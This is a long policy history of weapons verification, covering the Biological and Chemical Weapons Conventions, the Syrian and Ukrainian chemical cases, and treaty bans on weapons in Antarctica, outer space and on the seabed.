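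Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes. Their hosts had cleaned the laboratories, removed equipment and rehearsed innocent explanations. The visitors still left more suspicious because they had seen aerosol test chambers and production capacity that the explanations did not account for.

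Alibek, who had helped to organise the concealment, assumed that the Americans were cheating too until visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. The following year Alibek moved to the United States and told officials there about the programme. The lack of inspections had therefore sheltered Soviet cheating and also let the cheats believe that everyone else was doing the same.

Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it closed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits that September, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and outsiders never entered the main Russian military laboratories. The New Paradigms Forum speech says that Russia never properly declared the programme's end and that Vladimir Putin has returned to denying that it existed.

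Nobody used Article VI against the Soviet Union. In 1996, seventeen years after Sverdlovsk, the parties recorded that no state had ever invoked it. Russia first did so in 2022, accusing the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, and only Russia and China voted for it.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union might well have refused to sign a treaty that included them, and the 1991 visits show how much a prepared host can hide. But the visits also show that people with a few days of access can find reasons for suspicion that satellite images would not reveal.

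### The protocol that failed in 2001

As a first remedy, the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. They extended these confidence-building measures in 1991. Many states sent incomplete forms or none at all, and nobody was responsible for checking those submitted.

A more ambitious effort began with a group of government experts, known as VEREX, which met in 1992 and 1993. According to the Arms Control Association, VEREX evaluated 21 possible measures, some on site and some remote. In 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement. Many governments, including the American one, hoped to have a verification regime by 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference edges towards overhaul* (1996), but this was too optimistic.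 In a negotiating paper from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), even the word "verification" in "verification protocol" is in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed.

By spring 2001 the group's Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of some 200 pages. States would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have sent staff to randomly selected declared sites and investigated suspect sites if a party made an accusation.

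On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. The United States argued that the protocol would not help it catch violators, because a government could keep its weapons work away from declared sites or pass it off as medical work. It also objected that visits might expose biodefence work and the commercial secrets of the American biotechnology industry, the largest in the world, and feared that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls.

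Supporters replied that nobody had promised certain detection. They argued that declarations and visits would make it riskier to hide a weapons programme inside a civilian institute, as the Soviet Union had done, and would push a cheat towards secret sites that intelligence agencies might find. Hosts could have covered equipment and refused access to sensitive rooms, as they can in chemical weapons inspections. Some added that American negotiators had helped to narrow the declarations and visits and were now rejecting the text as weak.

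The American objections were that visits would be too weak to find a weapon and that they could expose trade secrets. Both can be true, because a company's secrets are at the site that inspectors visit, while a competent cheat's weapon is somewhere else. The better reply is that visits would have made cheating harder, though it is difficult to say how much harder, because nobody has run such a system for biology.

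In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The review conference then under way adjourned for a year, and the parties have not negotiated a binding verification text since.

### Talks since 2022

In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the BWC, which decides by consensus and has verification among its seven subjects. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chair circulated that October, proposes another group to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The new group would consider declarations, visits, investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation, whereas the BWC now has a secretariat of four staff.

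Between drafts, the United States appeared to change its position. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, considered the political signal more valuable than the technical proposal. She noted that AI could scan public information for hints of a secret programme, but no expert expected it to solve the verification problem alone.

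Few details followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes the event American officials held in Geneva on 15 December 2025 to explain the plan. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual forms, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno said AI might eventually support verification measures, but the speech's closing passage on verification did not mention it. The United States submitted no working paper.

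Some of these tools could be useful. An AI system that compares a country's publications, purchases and declarations might well spot a discrepancy that a human analyst would miss. But someone would then have to visit the laboratory, and the BWC gives nobody the right to do so. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime to which the parties have not agreed. Trump's speech also dwelt on "extremely risky research" into man-made pathogens. The BWC does not forbid research merely because it is dangerous, so even a tool that detected every risky experiment would not show which ones breached the treaty.

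The working group missed its target of finishing in December 2025. Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks for the website CBW Events, reports in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that by the end of August 2026 delegates had settled 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, including almost all of the list of topics for the proposed verification group. But agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States, a year after Trump's announcement, was questioning the words "legally-binding". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

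The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report is due at a review conference in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the following conference, expected in 2032.

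## Bans on development and stockpiling with inspection: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans development and stockpiling, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but it also has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Governments signed the CWC in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. The OPCW has 193 member states, according to Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons*. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have never signed.

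Disagreement over inspection delayed the negotiations for years. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice, which many officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. American officials then had to consider letting foreign inspectors into their own secret sites, and by 1991 they were asking for weaker rules. That year the United States also dropped its plan to keep 2 per cent of its chemical weapons until every state that had such weapons joined the convention. Chemical companies helped design the inspections and opened plants for trial runs, whereas the American biotechnology industry later resisted similar visits.

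### What Article I adds

*Article I*, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, binds each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons. The biological convention uses nearly the same verbs, but *Article I* also bans use and military preparations for use. Parties also may not help or encourage anyone else to do any of these things.

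Article I also requires parties to destroy their production plants and their chemical weapons, including any they have abandoned in another party's territory. The CWC allows no reservations to its articles, so a party cannot keep the right to retaliate with gas that many states kept under the Geneva Protocol.

The ban can cover even chlorine because it rests on the general purpose criterion, which defines a chemical weapon by its intended use. The treaty allows waterworks and plastics factories to use chlorine in huge amounts, but a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon if an air force intends to drop it on a town.

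### Declarations and the three schedules

Inspectors begin with a government's own declarations. Each new party has 30 days to submit them, according to OPCW's *Article I*, a page summarising the treaty's articles. A party must report its chemical weapons and where it keeps them, any plant that has made them since 1946, and its plans for destroying both. It also reports on its civilian chemical industry and updates that part every year.

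Inspectors could not monitor every chemical plant, so the drafters sorted the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. These determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. The ban also covers chemicals outside the schedules, such as chlorine, if they are intended for use as weapons.

| Group | Examples | Civilian uses | Plants open to routine inspection |
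|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agent, ricin | Almost none beyond research and medicine | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, from which chemists can make mustard agent | Inks and dyes | Those handling more than 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | Plastics and pesticides | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year |
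| Most other organic chemicals | Acetone, urea | Solvents and fertiliser | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year |

A party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine or testing protective equipment. The fourth row covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals because they may have equipment that could also make a weapon.

The parties can amend the schedules, but the process is slow. Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s, and the parties added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019, after an attack in England. The convention already banned Novichoks as weapons, but until the change took effect in 2020, nobody had to declare a laboratory that made them for a permitted purpose.

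### A routine inspection

An inspection of a Schedule 2 plant requires at least 48 hours' notice and may last up to four days. At a Schedule 3 plant or an ordinary organic chemical plant, the company gets five days' notice and the visit normally lasts one day. Inspectors compare the equipment and production records with the declaration, look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals, and sometimes take samples.

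Sampling can expose trade secrets, because the instrument that detects a nerve agent will also identify a company's unpatented product. Inspectors can therefore run the instrument with software that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty. This is a modest technical answer to the transparency–security trade-off, and it works because inspectors know in advance which molecules to look for.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and by 2023 it had made more than 4,000. About 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so an average site could expect a visit roughly once every twenty years, although inspectors visited riskier sites much more often. No inspection of a declared plant has publicly exposed a weapons programme. This is some evidence that governments do not use their declared industry for weapons, but it is not evidence about undeclared plants.

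### Destroying 72,304 tonnes

Eight states declared chemical weapons stocks totalling 72,304 tonnes of agent. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. India, South Korea, Syria, Libya, Albania and Iraq held the rest. Inspectors counted and sealed the munitions in storage and checked them again on arrival at the destruction plant. They then watched, in person and by camera, as workers burned the agent or broke it down with other chemicals. At the large plants, inspectors worked in shifts around the clock.

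The treaty set a 2007 deadline for destroying stockpiles and allowed an extension to 2012. Russia and the United States missed both, largely because destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive and because people living near the plants objected to incinerators. Russia finished in September 2017. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, and the OPCW announced that it had verified that every declared stockpile had been destroyed. The announcement did not cover the shells that Japanese forces abandoned in China in 1945, which Japan is still digging up and destroying.

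It is hard to say how much of this destruction the treaty caused. In 1985, before any treaty required it, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stock, and in 1990 the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts. The inspections probably mattered most because they let each country check that the other's stock was shrinking. Neither had to disarm without that assurance, as the United States had done with its biological weapons.

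### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors go only to declared sites, so Article IX lets any party demand an inspection of any place on another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's elected 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

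The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and let it inside within 108 hours. Under "managed access", the state may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit the team to rooms chosen at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it is hiding is not a chemical weapon. The team then has up to 84 hours to finish.

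No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran, among others, of breaching the treaty without requesting one. A government that requests an inspection has to reveal some of its intelligence and may prompt a request against itself. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can say they have cleared it. Four and a half days is also enough time to remove a small laboratory, though perhaps not every trace of what it made.

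A 1998 United States law weakened the procedure further. It allows the president to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The treaty allows neither restriction, and other governments could copy both. A government that cheats could still face a challenge inspection, but this looks less likely with each decade that passes without one.

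### Syria before 2024

Syria was outside the CWC until 2013. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968 but still built a large chemical arsenal. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The government of Bashar al-Assad denied responsibility. Under Russian and American pressure, Syria then agreed to join the CWC and give up its stockpile to avert air strikes (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, 2026).

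Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried all of it out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war, and several states helped to destroy it. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report to the Executive Council, records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. This was an achievement because it took weapons away from a government that was using them, and neither the Geneva Protocol nor the biological convention has a mechanism for doing so.

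But the declaration was false. Aircraft dropped sarin on the towns of Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun in April. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that the government had either hidden some sarin in 2013 or gone back to making it. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which they could buy openly, on several towns.

The earlier inspections helped identify the attacker. Chemists had analysed a sarin ingredient from the stock that Syria surrendered, and a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW found the same unusual impurities in samples from Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of that team's mandate in 2017. The following year, the CWC's parties voted to let the OPCW itself name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020, OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks on Ltamenah.

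The penalties were slow and light. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind the Ltamenah attacks and to correct its original declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The United States had bombed Syrian targets after the attacks at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Douma in 2018, but it acted on its own authority, not under the treaty.

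### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. By then the OPCW had identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014 and settled only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agent and munitions. The OPCW also had information on more than 100 places, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, that might have been part of the programme.

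By May 2026 OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations in Syria. Laboratories found chemical warfare agent in samples the teams took from decaying buried barrels. The Syrian authorities handed over dozens of boxes of documents and opened an investigation into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. The cylinders had already been reported to the OPCW when the investigation opened. The inspectors had to leave the country in March because of the regional war, and returned in the spring.

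In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in northern and central Syria. The rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta and the bombs were of the type that hit Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency. Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July.

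In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. The bombs were empty, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting that September. The much larger question of the missing agent is unresolved. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November a team found what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

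The final account of Syria's chemical weapons may never be complete. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" is possible (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Israeli air strikes on suspected stores after Assad's fall have made the search harder, because they may have destroyed evidence along with weapons.

Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* quotes Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, as saying the discovery confirmed that the old government had tried "unsuccessfully" to mislead inspectors. The attempt was unsuccessful in that inspectors had correctly said since 2014 that the declaration was inconsistent. But they could not find the bombs for more than ten years, until a government that wanted them found was in power.

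### Hidden stocks elsewhere, and deterrence

Libya had also concealed part of its chemical arsenal. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the CWC in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, and the OPCW began supervising its destruction. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that the old government had left out of its declaration.

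Russia is a different case because its government has not changed. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Industrial inspections were unlikely to find the poison beforehand, because an assassin needs only a few grams, which a chemist can make in one room.

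Inspection seems much better at preventing large arsenals than small ones. An army that plans to fight with gas needs hundreds of tonnes of agent, plants to make it, depots, filling lines and trained troops. Satellites, defectors or inspectors can reveal any of these. No party is known to have built an arsenal of that size since 1997. Even Syria, which cheated and was willing to kill civilians with gas, did not repeat a sarin attack on the scale of Ghouta, perhaps because it had so little sarin left.

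Inspections may not be the reason that many states have no chemical weapons. Many armies had already lost interest in gas, and most of the 193 parties never wanted it. A state that did want it could stay outside the treaty, as North Korea has. The treaty penalizes this by barring parties from selling Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties, but this has not led North Korea to disarm.

### Tear gas, lawful to own but not to fight with

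The CWC treats riot control agents differently from other toxic chemicals, in effect banning a use of them rather than their possession. It defines them as unscheduled chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that soon wear off. Article I forbids their use as a method of warfare, but police may use them, and a party may make and store as much as policing requires. The party must declare which agents it holds for riot control, but not the quantities.

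Tear gas seldom kills by itself, but in Vietnam American forces used one type, CS, to drive people out of bunkers and tunnels into the path of bullets and bombs. Soldiers attacked with gas also cannot easily tell which kind it is, so they may assume the worst and respond with something deadlier. The treaty does not define "method of warfare", and the United States has long held that its troops may use tear gas in some defensive situations, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war or rescuing a downed pilot. Many other parties read the rule more strictly.

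Because states may lawfully possess riot control agents, inspectors cannot prevent a breach by counting grenades in a depot. They can only investigate after a grenade has been used, as under the Geneva Protocol. Russia's war in Ukraine has tested this part of the treaty. By mid-2025 Ukraine had counted about 9,000 Russian attacks with riot control agents and other chemicals since the 2022 invasion, often using grenades dropped from drones into trenches.

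The OPCW has been slow to confirm incidents and has confirmed only a few. In November 2024 it reported that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, and in February 2025 it reported CS in samples from three more incidents. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit*, published in June 2025, covers an incident near the village of Mariivka on the Dnieper. On 28 February 2025 a Ukrainian border guard intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone. The head of the post shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away, and it crashed and caught fire. Guards who went to put out the fire saw two gas grenades beside the wreck.

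Ukrainian investigators collected the samples the next day. The OPCW team checked the seals, examined the data attached to photographs and videos, and interviewed six people. Two laboratories working separately found CS or its by-products in both grenades and in the soil and plants around them, which is strong evidence that CS was there. The report's summary does not name Russia and refers only to "the opposing troops". The team had come to give Ukraine technical help, which did not include deciding who was responsible.

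In July 2025, Ukraine asked the OPCW to set up a mechanism to identify perpetrators, like the one it had created for Syria. In November 2026, Ukraine published a 79-page report that blames Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in 2024. Vivdych (2026) writes in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met OPCW standards. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

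The alleged use of chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, is more serious. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so by definition it cannot be a riot control agent, and using it as a weapon breaks the main ban. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used it in Ukraine, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Russia accuses Ukraine of the same thing. In the Russian state media article *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, Aleshin (2026) dates two alleged attacks to 6 January and 17 April 2026. The OPCW's three published reports on Ukraine support neither accusation, since the agent they identify is CS.

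In late November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas in Ukraine, as Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports. The same week, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes. Russia has not lost its voting rights, as Syria did in 2021.

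## Bans on placing weapons in space, on the seabed and in Antarctica

An emplacement ban allows a state to own a weapon but not to put it in a named place. It is less restrictive than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its parties to hold chemical weapons anywhere. During the Cold War, governments agreed to emplacement bans for Antarctica, outer space and the seabed. Inspectors may go anywhere in Antarctica, but the agreements give no one the right to open a satellite to check for weapons.

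### Antarctica

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* forbids "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. Article V also forbids all nuclear explosions, even peaceful ones, and the dumping of radioactive waste.

The twelve original signatories may carry out inspections, as may later parties that do substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Each may appoint its own citizens as observers. The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent, including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. They may also inspect from the air. They remain under the jurisdiction of their own country, so the government being inspected cannot lawfully arrest them. Parties must also give advance notice of their expeditions and stations, and of any military personnel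 or equipment they plan to bring. Governments have carried out dozens of inspection tours since 1963, and none has publicly reported a forbidden base or weapon.

Soldiers and military equipment are lawful in Antarctica if they support science or another peaceful purpose, and the armed forces of Argentina and Chile run several of their countries' stations. The US Navy lawfully operated a nuclear reactor at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972, because Article V of the Antarctic Treaty bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste but not power plants. Satellite ground stations are harder to judge, because an observer who sees a dish antenna may not be able to tell whether its data go to weather forecasters or to an air force. The treaty also preserves every state's rights on the high seas south of 60° South, so warships may sail there.

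### Outer space

The United States proposed international checks on space objects in 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States in the Exploration*, the Soviet Union refused for years to discuss space unless the United States gave up missile bases abroad. The Soviet Union dropped that condition in 1963, and the UN General Assembly then called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this a legal obligation.

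Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids parties to "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, install such weapons on celestial bodies or otherwise station them in space. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but governments generally take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The treaty does not stop parties from owning these weapons, launching missiles through space or putting conventional weapons in orbit. Article IV reserves only the moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes", which makes it hard to read the treaty as a ban on every kind of weapon in space. The Arms Control Association notes that some analysts do read it that way, based on its many references to peaceful purposes.

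Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations and vehicles on the moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. No article provides for inspecting satellites. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, an essay based on archives, reports that American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Johnson administration officials argued instead that nothing in the treaty stopped one country from looking closely at another's satellite.

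In early 1967, American officials privately judged that the United States could detect almost any launch and track whatever reached low orbit, but might never identify a well-disguised bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had warned in 1966 that the country could not verify whether such weapons were in orbit. NASA pointed out that a satellite might be booby-trapped against inspectors. The administration went ahead with the ban because it thought one hidden bomb would not upset the strategic balance. It reasoned that an enemy would need many bombs in orbit to gain an advantage and could hardly conceal so large a programme.

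### The seabed

Negotiations on the seabed began with a Soviet proposal in March 1969 to ban all military uses of the seabed beyond twelve miles from the coast. FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* explains that this would have outlawed the fixed sensors that the United States used to track submarines and considered essential to its defence. The United States wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction. It argued that nobody could verify complete demilitarisation, whereas a nuclear weapons installation would be large and hard to build unseen, and a violator would need more than one or two.

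The American approach prevailed. Article I of NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971) forbids parties to "emplant or emplace" weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. It also covers structures specifically designed to store, test or launch them, so even an empty missile silo on the ocean floor there would be a breach. Inside the zone, the ban does not apply to a coastal state on its own seabed.

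Any party may observe another's activities on the seabed beyond that zone, provided it does not interfere with them. Small states without deep-sea equipment may ask others for help. If a party still has doubts after observing, it must consult the state responsible, and the two must then cooperate on "such further procedures for verification as may be agreed". These may include an inspection, but no party can enter an installation without the owner's consent. As a last resort, a party may go to the Security Council.

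Conventional mines and listening devices remain lawful on the seabed. The treaty also does not restrict submarines, which carry far more nuclear weapons than anyone was likely to install on the ocean floor. During the negotiations, the United States held that a submarine resting on the bottom is still a ship, so its missiles do not count as emplaced on the seabed.

### The Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit

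On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably testing a "fractional orbital bombardment system". The LBJ Library's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) contains the transcript and the internal government arguments that followed.

An ordinary intercontinental missile follows an arc that peaks at about 800 miles, but the Soviet missile would put its warhead into orbit at about 100 miles. Before the warhead completed an orbit, a rocket would slow it so that it dropped onto its target. It could approach from the south, which American early-warning radars did not cover, and its target would be unclear until the rocket fired, about three minutes before impact. McNamara thought the Soviet Union wanted the missile to destroy American bombers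 before they could take off. But the warhead would be smaller and much less accurate than one on an ordinary missile, and a new American radar could already detect such launches. The United States had considered building a similar system some years earlier and decided against it.

A reporter asked whether the Soviet Union had agreed to keep weapons out of space. McNamara replied that it had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit", so a fractional orbit was not a violation.

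The word "full" does not appear in Article IV. Edward Welsh, who ran the government's National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected the next day, correctly as a matter of physics, that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go round the Earth, even if it is brought down early.

Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff offered a better defence of McNamara's conclusion. The treaty bans objects "carrying" nuclear weapons, and nobody had evidence that the Soviet test vehicles carried any. He also argued that the drafters had meant to stop states from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime as a means of blackmail, a different problem from a missile that stayed in its silo until war broke out. But he worried that McNamara's distinction would cause trouble later. The Soviet vehicle could clearly make several orbits, and if it did so without a nuclear weapon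 aboard, the public might wrongly think the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

The State Department nevertheless told all its embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful if the warhead did not complete an orbit. Some of its officials had argued the opposite, according to The Space Review, which attributes the decision largely to the administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*, another essay in The Space Review, suggests that the lenient reading also protected America's nuclear-armed interceptors, which would enter space only in wartime. That benefit may have been limited, because the interceptors would have exploded without ever reaching orbit and so did not depend on the idea that a partial orbit does not count.

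On Keeny's reading of the treaty's purpose, a state may build orbital missiles, test them without warheads and keep them armed in silos. The Soviet Union did this with 18 launchers, which it began to deploy in 1968. A state might breach the treaty only when it launched a live warhead, and by then a nuclear war would probably have begun.

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), an American-Soviet agreement of 1979, banned systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit. According to NTI's summary, this ban, in Article IX, expressly included fractional orbital missiles. The article also banned missile launchers on the beds of internal waters, which the Seabed Treaty did not cover. The United States never ratified SALT II, although both governments said they would respect it. The United States gave up that commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation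 Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. By then the Soviet Union had dismantled its fractional orbital missile system.

No treaty now forbids a nuclear power from owning such a missile, and China tested an orbital system in 2021. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) reports that Russia tested its Sarmat missile in May 2026 and intends it to be able to reach the United States by the southern route. Stein thinks the Soviet system violated the spirit of the Outer Space Treaty. But the United States publicly defended that system as legal in 1967, so it is awkward for Washington to call a Russian or Chinese version illegal.

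### A nuclear weapon against satellites

In February 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a weapon to attack satellites, which officials soon described as nuclear. Vladimir Putin replied on 20 February that Russia did not intend to put nuclear weapons in space, as Diálogo reports. American officials were most suspicious of Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia had launched two years earlier into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under radiation. Samson, Walton and Brett (2025), in *FAQ*, quote the American official Mallory Stewart as saying that radiation in that orbit is higher than in normal low orbits, but not high enough for the accelerated testing Russia described. Some outside experts thought the satellite was mainly for observing the Earth.

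A nuclear explosion in low orbit would destroy or damage satellites within its line of sight and fill the region with charged particles, which the Earth's magnetic field could trap for almost a year. The United States learned this in July 1962, when it exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. The radiation eventually disabled at least six satellites, a large share of those then working. Thousands of satellites now orbit at similar heights, and few commercial ones are protected against such radiation.

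Several steps towards such a weapon are lawful for Russia, which already has nuclear weapons.

| Step | Does a treaty forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Design the weapon and build it on the ground | No |
| Orbit an unarmed satellite to test its electronics | No |
| Orbit a satellite with a dummy warhead | No |
| Keep an armed satellite on a rocket, ready for launch | No |
| Put the armed satellite into orbit | Yes, the Outer Space Treaty |
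| Explode the warhead in space | Yes, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, at least in peacetime |
| Keep a nuclear missile on the ground for use against satellites | No |

In the 1960s and early 1970s, the United States kept nuclear-armed Thor missiles on a Pacific island for use against satellites.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan tried to extend the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit to cover their development. Their draft Security Council resolution called on states "not to develop" nuclear weapons specifically designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. That December the General Assembly passed a resolution that also urged states not to develop such weapons, by 167 votes to 4 with 6 abstentions, and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so developing these weapons remains lawful.

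The evidence since then suggests that Russia has not put a nuclear weapon in orbit, though outsiders cannot be certain. The German research institute SWP (2025) describes a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon, but notes American media reports that it carries a dummy warhead. A dummy warhead would not breach Article IV, but it would make Russia's claim that the satellite is for scientific purposes much harder to believe. American analysts cited in the Taipei Times (2025) say the satellite has appeared to spin out of control and may no longer work. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, still described Russia as "thinking about placing in orbit" a nuclear weapon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026).

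Russia's interest is easier to understand now that the United States has more than a few important satellites. Stein argues that Russian planners want to be able to destroy large commercial constellations, which have helped Ukraine, as well as the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump ordered in January 2025. Conventional missiles can destroy a few satellites but not thousands.

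The weapon also undermines the American reasoning of 1966, when officials accepted that a single bomb might go unnoticed because one bomb aimed at a city would not change the balance between two large arsenals. A single warhead exploding in low orbit, however, could disable satellites belonging to dozens of countries. Verification would now require detecting a single bomb, which the Joint Chiefs had said the United States could not do.

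### The Russian and Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China have campaigned since 2008 for a treaty to ban all weapons in space, not just weapons of mass destruction. Their draft would also forbid the threat or use of force against another party's space objects. Under the draft, a weapon that follows only part of an orbit still counts as placed in space, which would settle the argument between McNamara and Welsh in Welsh's favour.

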